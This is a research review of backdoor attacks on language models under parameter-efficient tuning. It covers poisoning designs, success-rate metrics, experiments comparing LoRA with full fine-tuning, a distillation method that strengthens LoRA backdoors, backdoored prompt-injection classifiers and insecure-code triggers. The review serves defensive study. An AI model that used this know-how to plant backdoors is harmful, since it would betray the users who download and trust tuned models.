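# Backdoors under parameter-efficient tuning of pretrained models

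## What parameter-efficient tuning changes, and where a backdoor can sit

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) adapts a pretrained model to a new task by training a small set of parameters while the model's own weights stay frozen. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and act normally otherwise. Few users train a large model from scratch. Instead, they download a pretrained one from a public repository, perhaps with a small add-on that somebody else trained, and tune it on data they may not have written themselves. An attacker could have tampered with the model, the add-on or the data.

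Researchers have asked whether an attacker can plant a backdoor when training changes only a small set of parameters, and whether tuning those parameters on clean data removes a backdoor already in the downloaded model. The answers to both depend on which parameters training changes and which it leaves fixed.

### Full fine-tuning and the frozen base

A neural network transforms its input through a long series of weight matrices, whose entries make up most of its parameters. In full fine-tuning, the user starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them by training on examples of the new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out in *LoRA* that the change to the weights then has as many entries as the weights themselves. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, each new task would need another 175 billion numbers.

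PEFT avoids this by dividing the parameters into two sets. In the notation of *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for such methods, Θ is the frozen pretrained set, Φ is the trained set, and tuning solves

Φ* = arg min over Φ of L(D; {Θ, Φ})

where L is the loss (the measure of error that training pushes down) on the task's data D. The loss depends on both sets, but the minimisation runs over Φ alone. From here on, the pretrained model is the *base* and the small trained part is the *module*.

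Frozen weights don't change during training, but the tuned model still uses them to process every input. If the base model contains a backdoor, this includes the frozen weights that carry it.

### What each method trains

Most methods in this literature tune Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A Transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each vector separately.

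**Adapters** are small new blocks inside the layers. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) puts two in each layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward step. An adapter reduces a vector of width d to a smaller width m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original vector. That takes 2md + d + m parameters, so with d = 768 and m = 64 one adapter has 99,136. The blocks begin close to the identity function, so the network behaves almost exactly like the base when training starts. The original attention and feed-forward weights stay frozen, but the layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale the vectors, are trained along with the adapters and the final classification layer. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, this design scored 80.0, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning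 of BERT, a Google language model, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task.

**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W₀ of size d × k alone and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices, B of size d × r and A of size r × k. For an input vector x the layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx

The inner dimension r is the rank. In the smaller BERT models, which have a width of 768, a 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. At rank 8, A and B each have 768 × 8 = 6,144 entries, so the update trains 12,288 parameters, about 2% as many as the matrix has. The share falls as matrices grow. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example width. At that width, a rank-8 update has 65,536 parameters against nearly 16.8 million in the matrix, or 0.4%. The share is lower still over a whole model, because users normally attach LoRA to only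 some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights in their experiments.

Because the update has rank r, it depends on the input x only through the r numbers in Ax, and it can change the layer's output in at most r directions. Hu and colleagues set B to zero at the start, so a LoRA-tuned model initially behaves exactly like the base model. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and keep a single matrix of the original size. The merged model runs as fast as the base, and its file doesn't record which part of the weights came from tuning.

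Prompt-based methods add trained vectors for the model to attend to, without changing its weight matrices. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced **prompt-tuning**, which places trained vectors before the input's embeddings. These vectors form a soft prompt and need not match the embedding of any word. The number of parameters is the embedding width times the prompt's length, so a prompt of five vectors for the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 has 20,480 parameters.

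**Prefix-tuning** (Li and Liang, 2021) trains vectors that stand in for the activations of extra tokens at every layer, so the prefix can act directly on each layer's computation. The language model stays frozen, and the prefix is about 0.1% of its size. Optimising the vectors directly proved unstable, so a helper network generates them during training. Afterwards, the user discards the helper and keeps the vectors.

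**P-tuning** has two versions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced version 1 in *GPT Understands, Too*. It trains prompt vectors at chosen places in an input template and generates them with a small recurrent network. The researchers froze the base model when they tested fact retrieval, but on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, they trained the whole base along with the prompt, which is not PEFT. Readers of a backdoor paper that reports "P-tuning v1" therefore need to know which setting it used. Version 2, introduced by Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) in *P-Tuning v2*, keeps the base frozen throughout and trains vectors at every layer, along with a newly initialised classification layer. The trained parameters amount to 0.1% to 3% of the model's parameter count, compared with roughly 0.01% when the vectors are only at the input.

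| Method | What trains | What stays frozen | Reported or worked size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Nothing | 100% |
| Adapters | Two small blocks per layer, layer normalisation, classifier | Attention and feed-forward weights | 0.5–8% of the base |
| LoRA | Thin matrices A and B beside chosen weight matrices | All original matrices | r(d + k) per matrix; 2% at width 768, rank 8 |
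| Prompt-tuning | Vectors before the input | Whole base | 20,480 parameters for 11 billion |
| Prefix-tuning | Vectors at every layer | Whole base | About 0.1% |
| P-tuning v1 | Input-level vectors and a small encoder | Whole base for fact retrieval; nothing on SuperGLUE | Depends on the setting |
| P-tuning v2 | Vectors at every layer, classifier | Whole base | 0.1–3% |

### How a backdoor gets in

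A model acquires a backdoor through training. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's objective as a sum of two losses. One covers ordinary examples with their correct labels, and minimising it keeps the model useful. The other covers examples that contain the trigger, paired with the output the attacker wants. A model with a low loss on both behaves normally on ordinary text, so testing it on held-out clean data raises no suspicion.

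The trigger can be almost any recognisable feature. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) used a rare string of letters, a fixed sentence and a syntactic structure. The rare string helps the attacker because ordinary text seldom contains it, so the backdoor stays dormant. A syntactic pattern is harder for a reader to notice but may appear in ordinary data by chance.

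Poisoned examples also differ in their labels. Suppose the attacker wants a film-review classifier to output "negative" whenever the trigger appears. In changed-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to positive reviews and relabels them negative, so anyone who checked those examples by hand would see that the labels are wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already negative, so every label is correct and the poisoning is harder to spot. However, this plausibly teaches the model a weaker link between the trigger and the label, because the words of the review already explain the label. With changed labels, only the trigger explains it. Results from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable, even at the same number of poisoned examples.

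### What the attack success rate counts

The studies repeatedly use two measurements. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and it shows whether the model still performs its task. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack has its intended effect. Both are needed to interpret a result, because a module may have a low ASR largely because it never learned the task.

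A second survey, *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), defines attack success rate (ASR) for a single target label as the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to that label. Cheng and colleagues use the name label flip rate and count only inputs that did not already belong to the target class. Without this exclusion, a clean model with perfect accuracy would have an ASR of 50% on a test set split evenly between two classes, because it correctly gives the target label to half of the inputs.

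Even with that exclusion, a clean model's ASR is not zero, because clean models make mistakes. Zhao, Gan and colleagues report 92.99% clean accuracy for an unpoisoned, fully fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. If its error rate is the same for both classes, that model puts about 7% of the non-target sentences into the target class. The trigger can raise this rate, since an inserted sentence or rewritten syntax may change what the text means. Cheng and colleagues warn that such shifts lead researchers to overestimate an attack. Researchers can account for both effects by running the same triggered inputs through a model trained without poisoned data and reporting its ASR alongside. Zhao, Gan and colleagues' results tables list accuracy but no ASR for the clean models. This hardly matters for a rare-string trigger with a reported ASR close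 to 100%, but when a syntactic trigger has a middling ASR, readers can't tell how much of the effect comes from the backdoor and how much from damage to the sentence.

*Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024), a study of defences for PEFT, inserts each of six triggers separately into a test input and counts a success if any version gets any wrong label where an unpoisoned model answers correctly. The unpoisoned model provides a baseline, and accepting any wrong label suits attacks that do not aim at one known label. However, this definition is far easier to satisfy. If each trigger caused an error 20% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the six would succeed on about 74% of inputs. Real triggers are unlikely to be independent, but trying six clearly raises the measured success rate.

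The same researchers also report the maximum and average ASR for attacks that target one specific label, and these can differ greatly from the first figure. For one LoRA-tuned model on SST-2, protected by a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, the any-of-six ASR was 56.22%, the maximum for a specific label was 100% and the average was 18.94%. None of these rates can be calculated from the others. ASRs from different papers can be safely compared only when the papers define ASR the same way. Comparisons between PEFT and full fine-tuning within one paper, on the same triggered inputs, are more reliable.

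### Three situations

Whether later tuning can weaken a backdoor depends first on which parameters store it. Cheng and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's capabilities and the stage of the model's life that the attack affects. For the two questions here, it is more useful to sort them by where the backdoor is stored, which gives three cases.

| Situation | Where the backdoor is stored | Does later tuning change those parameters? |
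|---|---|---|
| A. Clean base, poisoned tuning data | The module | Only if somebody goes on training the module |
| B. Poisoned base, clean tuning data | The base's weights | No under PEFT; yes under full fine-tuning |
| C. Poisoned module that a user goes on tuning | The module | Yes |

In **Situation A**, the base model is clean but the tuning examples are poisoned, and the question is whether the module can learn the backdoor. Zhao, Jia and colleagues write this as the same two-part loss as before, minimised over the module's parameters alone, so the module must encode the whole link between trigger and target in, say, a few prompt vectors or a rank-8 update. It is not obvious that it can, and some experiments find that PEFT modules learn triggers poorly. If the module does learn the backdoor, taking it off should in principle restore the original model, because the base's weights have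 not changed.

In **Situation B**, the question is whether tuning removes a backdoor that the attacker trained into the base before uploading it. Kim and colleagues describe the usual case, in which a user downloads the base, freezes it, attaches a randomly initialised module and trains that module on clean data. The module has no backdoor at the start and no poison enters during tuning, but the weights that hold the backdoor do not change. Under LoRA, the matrix B starts at zero, so the user begins with the backdoor at full strength.

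The backdoor may still stop working, because the module adds its own output at many points between the model's input and output and could alter or overwhelm the signal that the trigger produces. In LoRA, W₀x is still present when x contains the trigger, and whether the attack works depends on how BAx changes the result. Whether a module trained on clean data disrupts the signal has to be tested, and several experiments find that the base model's backdoor can survive PEFT.

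In **Situation C**, the base is clean, but an attacker trained and published the module. The user downloads the module and continues training it on clean data, which changes the same parameters that hold the backdoor. Zhao, Gan and colleagues contrast their own attacks, which poison the whole base by full fine-tuning, with the work of Naibin Gu and colleagues (2023), who poisoned through PEFT and examined how easily such a backdoor fades.

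One situation can lead to another. Suppose someone tunes a LoRA module on poisoned data (situation A), merges it into the weights and uploads the result as an ordinary pretrained model. A user who then attaches a new module to that model is in situation B, and cannot remove the poisoned part without knowing what the merge added. If the uploader publishes the module separately instead, a user who continues training it is in situation C.

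### Backdoor forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Houlsby and colleagues proposed frozen weights as a solution. Tasks share a base that never changes and each has its own adapter, so learning a new task cannot damage an old one. They write that the model has "perfect memory of previous tasks".

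Liu, Zheng and colleagues may have seen the same effect when they compared P-tuning v1 with full fine-tuning on fact retrieval. With the weights of GPT2-xl (a 1.5-billion-parameter model) frozen, trained prompts recovered 54.4% of the facts tested, against 44.9% after full fine-tuning. They suggested that changing the weights might have destroyed stored facts, but they did not test that explanation separately. For BERT-base, the gap was under one percentage point.

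A backdoor is a link between a trigger and a target that the network has learned. Backdoor forgetting happens when later training weakens this link by changing the parameters that carry it, which benefits the user. Zhao, Gan and colleagues describe full fine-tuning on clean data as an effective defence for this reason. They argue that PEFT, which updates few parameters, has less opportunity to overwrite the link.

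This forgetting is a side effect, however. Clean data contain few or no triggers, so almost nothing in the user's training set penalises the backdoor. It fades only to the extent that learning the new task changes the weights it depends on. If the trigger is a rare string, its embedding may hardly change even when the rest of the network does. Full fine-tuning may therefore weaken the backdoor but does not guarantee it, and the same is true of continued training of a poisoned module in situation C. Under PEFT in situation B, the frozen weights do not change, so a backdoor in them cannot fade. The module may mask it, but the backdoor is still in the file, and a user who detaches the module or swaps in another for a different task restores the original poisoned base.

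## Experiments that poison the tuning data

In situation A the base is clean, and the attacker controls only some of the examples on which the user tunes it. A researcher can test how much the tuning method matters by tuning the same base twice on the same poisoned dataset, once with every weight free to change and once training only a module. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, a separate paper from their defence study, using the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open language model from Meta.

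The experiments used three text-classification datasets: SST-2, CR (customer reviews labelled positive or negative) and AG's News (news items sorted into four topics). The poisoning was clean-label, meaning that the poisoned examples kept their correct labels. The four attacks came from earlier work and differ mainly in the trigger. BadNet inserts a rare string, InSent inserts a fixed sentence, SynAttack rewrites the text into an unusual syntactic form, and ProAttack uses the wording of the prompt around the text. The LoRA module had rank 8, which left 0.12% of the model's parameters trainable.

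| Attack | SST-2, full | SST-2, LoRA | CR, full | CR, LoRA | AG's News, full | AG's News, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.23% | 15.51% | 100% | 55.72% | 98.67% | 49.51% |
| InSent | 99.78% | 78.22% | 100% | 47.82% | 96.49% | 75.26% |
| SynAttack | 99.01% | 81.08% | 98.54% | 86.25% | 95.93% | 82.30% |
| ProAttack | 99.89% | 37.84% | 99.79% | 29.94% | 82.07% | 65.93% |

LoRA had lower ASR and higher clean accuracy in all twelve pairs (for BadNet on SST-2, clean accuracy was 95.00% against 94.07%). The modules had therefore learned their tasks, but they had learned the link between the trigger and the label poorly.

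Zhao and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, and some of their results suggest that it is wide. In a later ablation, they trained the LoRA module on the ordinary classification loss alone, which should be equivalent to plain LoRA. BadNet's ASR was 28.07% on CR, compared with 55.72% in the main comparison, and 73.07% on AG's News, compared with 49.51%. Differences of 20 points between two LoRA figures may therefore mean little. The 84-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on SST-2 is much too large to dismiss this way, and the ablation gave a similar LoRA figure there (15.73%). They also ran LoRA on three larger models (LLaMA-8B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B), where BadNet's ASR on SST-2 was between 31% and 65%, but they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning only on OPT.

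### How many poisoned examples it takes

Zhao and colleagues next varied the number of poisoned examples for BadNet on SST-2. Under full fine-tuning, the ASR approached 100% with more than 250 poisoned examples. Under LoRA it also rose, but only to 54.57% with 1,500, more than a fifth of the 6,920 examples in the training set. In another test, full fine-tuning on just 50 poisoned examples gave BadNet an ASR of 74.26%, higher than LoRA's with 1,500.

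The attack success rate under LoRA had not levelled off, however. It was 15.51% with 1,000 poisoned examples, so most of the rise came with the last 500. It seems more likely that the attack needs more poisoned examples under LoRA than that LoRA caps its success rate.

A study with finer steps shows such a threshold clearly. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tuned rank-16 LoRA modules on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to sort user prompts into benign prompts and prompt injections (text written to hijack an AI system's instructions). To a clean training set of 546 examples, Lelle added 3 to 50 injection prompts that contained a trigger and were falsely labeled "benign". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 60 injection prompts in the test set that the classifier labels benign once they contain the trigger.

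The ASR was 1.7%, or one prompt in 60, with either no poisoned examples or 10. It rose to a mean of 31.1% with 15 examples, 72.8% with 20 and 91.7% with 23, and reached 100% with 25, about 4% of the training data. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.4%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished the working backdoors from the failed ones.

Between 15 and 24 poisoned examples, each point is the mean of three runs with different random seeds. The runs varied widely in the middle of the climb. With 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation was 21.7 points and the mean ASR was lower than with 21. Lelle attributes this to which prompts the attacker happens to poison. But each seed also changed the module's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the experiment cannot separate the three causes. Whatever the cause, a single run near the threshold is weak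 evidence of how vulnerable a method is, and most of Zhao and colleagues' LoRA figures fall in this middle range.

The threshold also depends on the base model and the trigger. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, five poisoned examples gave an ASR of 58%, and 15 were enough to saturate it. On Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples produced a nearly saturated backdoor with two seeds but an ASR of only 30% with the third. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, 25 examples gave a mean ASR of 79.4% with a longer trigger made of common English words, compared with 100% for the original trigger.

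Lelle added poison to a fixed clean set, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments that varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI lets customers tune through its API. When the poison was scattered at random through training, success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. The experiments did not vary the tuning method, so it remains to be seen whether the rule holds equally for every kind of module. If it does, a "1% poison rate" is an incomplete description, since it can mean 10 examples or 10,000.

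### What the labels contribute

Lelle changed the labels of the poisoned examples, whereas Zhao and colleagues, in their main comparison, did not. That probably explains part of the difference between 25 examples and more than 1,000. Zhao and colleagues tested it with an ablation in which the poisoned examples were relabelled:

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning, changed labels | LoRA, changed labels | LoRA, clean labels (BadNet) |
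|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 60.84% | 15.51% |
| CR | 99.79% | 89.19% | 55.72% |
| AG's News | 98.63% | 78.26% | 49.51% |

The ablation does not specify the trigger. If it was BadNet's rare string, relabelling raised LoRA's attack success rate by 29 to 45 points. LoRA still trailed full fine-tuning on every dataset.

To explain the gap, Zhao and colleagues turn to the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good internal representation should retain. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the representation that the network computes from X. The mutual information I(A;B) measures, in bits, how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The theory asks for the Z that minimises

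I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term penalises detail carried over from the input, the second rewards information that helps predict the label, and β sets their relative weight. On this argument, a clean-label trigger adds nothing relevant to the task, so training tends to discard it. A PEFT module changes few parameters, so it discards more information, and I(Z;Y) is no higher under PEFT than under full fine-tuning.

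The part about labels is sound, except that a clean-label trigger does predict the label on its own. If SST-2's classes are equal in size and the attacker puts the trigger into 1,000 of the negative reviews, every triggered review is negative, and knowing whether the trigger is present gives about 0.16 bits of the one bit needed to determine the label. But the words of the review already determine the label, so a model that reads sentiment well gains almost nothing more from the trigger. Relabelling removes this redundancy, and LoRA learned the relabelled examples better.

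The conclusion about PEFT does not follow from information bottleneck theory. An ideal bottleneck would discard a redundant trigger whichever parameters were trained, yet full fine-tuning learned the clean-label triggers almost perfectly. When the labels are changed, the trigger is needed to predict them, but LoRA still reached only 60.84% on SST-2, against 100% for full fine-tuning. The inequality between the two methods only restates the experimental result, because the objective does not depend on how many parameters are trained. Ordinary classification training also has no explicit penalty on I(X;Z). The theory gives a reason why clean-label poisoning is hard in general, but explaining the difference between tuning methods requires an argument about low-rank updates themselves, which later kernel-based work attempts.

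### Rank, and whether the module has room

A simple alternative explanation is that a small module lacks the capacity to store a backdoor on top of its task. The rank experiments seem to support this. When Zhao and colleagues raised the trainable share of OPT's parameters from 0.12% to 3.68%, BadNet's ASR on SST-2 rose from 15.51% to 74.92%. LoRA's size is proportional to its rank, so the larger module must have had a rank of around 250, far above what most users choose.

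Lelle found the same trend at ordinary ranks. With 25 poisoned examples, rank 8 gave a mean ASR of 52.8% across three seeds (range 51.7% to 55.0%), while ranks 16 and 32 both gave 100%. Clean accuracy was about 96% at all three ranks, so only the backdoor benefited from a rank above 8.

However, comparisons across methods fit the capacity explanation less well. Zhao and colleagues ran ProAttack on SST-2 with four tuning methods. The attack success rate was 39.93% with prompt-tuning, 37.84% with LoRA, 36.85% with prefix-tuning and 13.64% with P-tuning. Prompt-tuning usually trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, yet it learned this backdoor about as well.

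Their remedy for the attacker bears on the question more directly. It uses distillation, in which one model, the student, trains to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher here is small: a BERT model that the attacker poisons by full fine-tuning until its ASR exceeds 95%. The student is the large model, with its base frozen and a LoRA module attached. The module trains on the poisoned data with a loss that has three parts:

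ℓ = α ℓ_ce + β ℓ_kd + γ ℓ_fa

Here ℓ_ce is the ordinary classification loss. The distillation term ℓ_kd is the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's class scores. The alignment term ℓ_fa is the squared distance between their final internal vectors, after an extra linear layer maps BERT's vectors to the student's width. The weights α, β and γ balance the three terms.

On OPT and SST-2, this raised BadNet's ASR from 15.51% to 94.94%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.00% to 93.47%. The average ASR over the four large models rose from 35.91% to 94.39%. Clean accuracy fell more in some settings. With SynAttack on CR, OPT's clean accuracy dropped from 92.00% to 86.71%, which a careful user might notice.

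Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the loss, again with BadNet and OPT:

| Loss used | SST-2 | CR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 15.73% | 28.07% | 73.07% |
| Classification and alignment | 14.08% | 27.86% | 70.58% |
| Classification and distillation | 72.28% | 34.10% | 92.11% |
| All three | 94.94% | 98.75% | 94.11% |

Alignment by itself achieved nothing. Distillation did most of the work on SST-2 and AG's News, while on CR the attack needed both.

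Limited capacity in the module doesn't easily explain these results. The frozen base model and the module's rank were the same, so a rank-8 update that carried both the task and the backdoor existed, but training on the labels alone did not find it. A plausible reason is that a negative review is labeled "negative" with or without the trigger, so training on labels does not require the model to distinguish the two cases. A poisoned teacher probably scores them differently, and a student that has to match those scores must represent the trigger. In another test, LLaMA-13B was trained with a poisoned teacher but clean examples, and BadNet's ASR was only about 2% on each dataset. Without triggered inputs, the teacher's scores contain no trace of the backdoor for the student to copy.

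On this reading, a low rank can already hold the backdoor, but a higher rank helps the attacker because ordinary training finds the backdoor more easily. The distillation attack lies outside situation A because it requires control of the whole training process, and Zhao and colleagues assume a victim who hands the training over to the attacker. The plain LoRA results apply to someone who runs an ordinary LoRA job on a poisoned dataset.

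### Fitting less on purpose, and a result that points the other way

If a model learns the task before it learns the trigger, a defender could stop training early. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. Their defence restricts how closely a model fits the poisoned data, so that it learns the main features of the task and neglects the trigger. A defender can do this by reducing the model's trainable capacity, training for fewer passes through the data, or lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

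On this view, a rank-8 LoRA module may be an unintended case of moderate fitting, and its learning rate matters as much as its rank. Zhao and colleagues report a single learning rate for their classification models, 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is common for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA. Lelle trained LoRA modules at ten times that rate, and they learned a backdoor from 25 examples. Without a LoRA run that is longer or uses a higher rate, it is unclear how much of the gap on OPT comes from LoRA itself and how much from slow training.

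The learning rate matters again in the one comparison with the opposite result. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning in text generation without a trigger in the usual sense. The attacker picks a task, such as writing a poem from a title, and supplies responses that mention a chosen entity, such as a particular country. The attack succeeds if the tuned model mentions that entity when it performs the task. Each training set had 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 ordinary ones from 20 other tasks.

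The mean attack success rate was 43.1% under LoRA and 4.7% under full fine-tuning. It was higher under LoRA in all three models: 40.3% against 2.1% for Qwen-2-7B, 47.9% against 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 41.1% against 9.0% for Gemma-2-9B. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the poison's small signal across all the weights, while LoRA concentrates it in a few directions.

But their LoRA runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and their full fine-tuning runs 10⁻⁵. Practitioners often use a lower rate for full fine-tuning because a high one can damage the model, but it means that the learning rate and the set of trained parameters changed together. Moderate fitting predicts less poisoning at the lower rate whichever parameters are trained. Their capability tests are consistent with this. On three standard benchmarks, the scores of the fully tuned models differed from the originals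 by 0.4 points on average, against 0.8 for the LoRA models. Such small shifts are weak evidence about how much a model changed, but they give no sign that full fine-tuning fitted the data more closely.

This task also favours the attacker more than a triggered classifier does. None of the ordinary examples came from the poisoned task, so the training set had no clean poems to contradict the poisoned ones. A module that learns a trigger on SST-2 has to learn an exception to a rule that thousands of other reviews support, whereas here it only has to learn to write the poems.

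| Study | Base | Poisoned examples | Who wrote the target output | LoRA rank and learning rate | ASR, LoRA | ASR, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, BadNet on SST-2 | OPT-1.3B | 1,000 of 6,920 | Original label kept | 8; 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.51% | 99.23% |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25 added to 546 | Attacker changes label | 16; 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% | No comparison |
| Sun and colleagues | Three models, 7–9 billion | 10 added to 1,000 | Attacker writes response | 64; 10⁻⁴ | 43.1% | 4.7% (at 10⁻⁵) |

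More poisoned examples helped the attacker in nearly every test, and so did a higher rank wherever researchers varied it. Letting the attacker choose the outputs also helped in the one direct test. The effect of training length is less certain. Lelle's 200 updates of 16 examples come to between five and six passes through the data, and Sun and colleagues used six passes, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of passes. These conditions matter enough that it is too broad to say LoRA either resists or invites poisoning. A user with a rank-8 module, a low learning rate and correctly labelled data is much safer than one with a rank-64 module, a higher learning rate and responses written by a stranger.

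Which tokens the loss covers can matter as much as the rank. In their main runs, Sun and colleagues computed the loss only on the response, as many practitioners do. When they also included the instruction, the mean ASR under LoRA dropped from 38.6% to 17.7%, and for Qwen-2-7B it dropped from 37.1% to 4.4%.

### Code models, and what a classifier cannot show

Code models seem useful for testing poisoned tuning data because a successful attack makes them write insecure software. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven PEFT methods on eight code models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. They also tested TrojanPuzzle, an attack that hides its triggers in the explanatory text inside code. They report that prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning cut triggered vulnerabilities from 19 to 7, and conclude that PEFT defends against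 contaminated training data.

This result does not show whether a soft prompt or prefix learns a backdoor when its own training data are poisoned. The study trained its modules to make models write safer code, using 140,668 snippets that had passed security checks. A drop after such training could come from the module masking or counteracting bad behaviour, which is the question in situation B. The counts are also small, but the result is encouraging for people who tune on vetted code.

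Poisoning code generation may also take more effort than poisoning a classifier. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code whenever the developer's existing code follows a certain formatting style. In exploratory experiments, fine-tuning on vulnerable code from open sources did not work well, because the code was of poor quality and its functions varied too much. They instead used synthetic data, with 13,638 to 32,706 training samples for each type of vulnerability. They trained the model in two rounds, first to continue code in the style of the prompt and then to associate one style with the vulnerability. For one type, the highest reported ASR was 95%, on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their attacker runs the training and publishes the finished model, so these results are little evidence of what an attacker could do by only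 adding a few files to someone else's dataset.

A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so an attack on it succeeds by changing a single choice. In open-ended text, success depends on what the attacker wants the model to write. Sun and colleagues found that the mean ASR under LoRA was 33.7% for responses of about 100 words and 11.4% for responses of 1,000. When each poisoned response mentioned a fixed entity five times instead of once, the ASR rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. The average ASR was 38.8% for poems, where almost any entity fits, and 12.3% for stories that had to incorporate given facts. A sentiment test would not show any of this variation. Zhao and colleagues tested LoRA on two generation tasks and found an ASR of 83.97% for summaries and 61.41% for mathematical reasoning, but they did not include full fine-tuning for comparison.

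Classification tests can also hide how broad a backdoor is, because they usually measure the ASR only on the exact trigger used in training. Lelle checked this with 42 prefixes. The trigger was a citation of a numbered RFC, a type of internet standards document. After 50 poisoned examples, the Qwen module let through 96% of injection prompts that cited some other RFC and section, but only 17% of those with similar citations of other standards and security bodies. The backdoor was apparently tied to the token "RFC". In Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples of the same poison tied it to the citation's first word, "per". In the two runs where the backdoor took hold, prefixes that began with those letters had a mean ASR of 84% to 90%, including a nonsense phrase that started with "perfunctory". The two base models had similar ASRs on the exact trigger, but the Llama backdoor would fire on a much wider range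 of ordinary text.

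## Prompts and prefixes trained by an attacker

In another group of studies, the attacker trains a prompt on a clean base model, then publishes it or supplies it through a service, and the victim uses it unchanged. These experiments test whether a very small module can carry a backdoor, not whether a user's own training would introduce one. The scenario is realistic because people share and sell prompts. OpenPrompt, a toolkit from Tsinghua University, lets users load prompts that third parties have trained.

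### Two losses on one small prompt

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PPT*, trained soft prompts of 20 vectors on frozen copies of BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and T5. The versions they used have a width of 768, so the whole prompt has 15,360 parameters. Their objective, which the other attacks share in some form, is the usual two-part backdoor loss, minimised over the prompt alone:

p* = arg min over p of Σ L(f(x, p), y) + λ Σ L(f(x ⊕ τ, p), t)

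The first sum runs over clean examples and the second over poisoned ones. Here f is the frozen base combined with the prompt p, y is the correct label of x, x ⊕ τ is x with the trigger τ added, and t is the attacker's target. The weight λ sets how much the attack counts relative to the task. Some studies set λ explicitly, while Du and colleagues control the balance through the share of poisoned examples.

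Ordinary prompt-tuning on a poisoned dataset would minimise the same quantity. The attacker's advantage comes from choosing the data and the training settings. Du and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set by inserting a rare string as the trigger and changing the labels.

On eight text-classification datasets, the ASR was between 99.19% and 100% for all three base models. Du and colleagues also measured the ASR of prompts trained on clean data. It was at most 10.5% on the sentiment, toxicity and spam datasets, so nearly all of the effect there comes from the backdoor. It was higher on RTE, a small dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A clean RoBERTa prompt had an ASR of 43.83% on RTE because its accuracy was only 62.81%.

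On clean inputs, the poisoned prompts were about as accurate as clean ones. With BERT and RoBERTa, accuracy never fell by much more than one point. T5's accuracy fell further on the two sentence-pair tasks, from 92.53% to 81.36% on QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and from 76.53% to 70.76% on RTE.

Du and colleagues then tested how much a prompt can hold. A single trained vector, or 768 numbers, still gave an ASR of 99%. They also put five backdoors into one 20-vector prompt for SST-5, a film-review dataset with five ratings, with each trigger forcing a different rating. The ASR stayed above 99% with every base model. With all five backdoors, T5's clean accuracy fell from 55.11% to 41.99%, so their conclusion that the extra backdoors did not harm the task holds only for the other two base models.

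A plausible reason so few parameters can hold a backdoor is that the frozen base model can already distinguish a rare string from ordinary words and produce the word "negative", so the prompt only has to connect the two.

### Triggers fitted to the model

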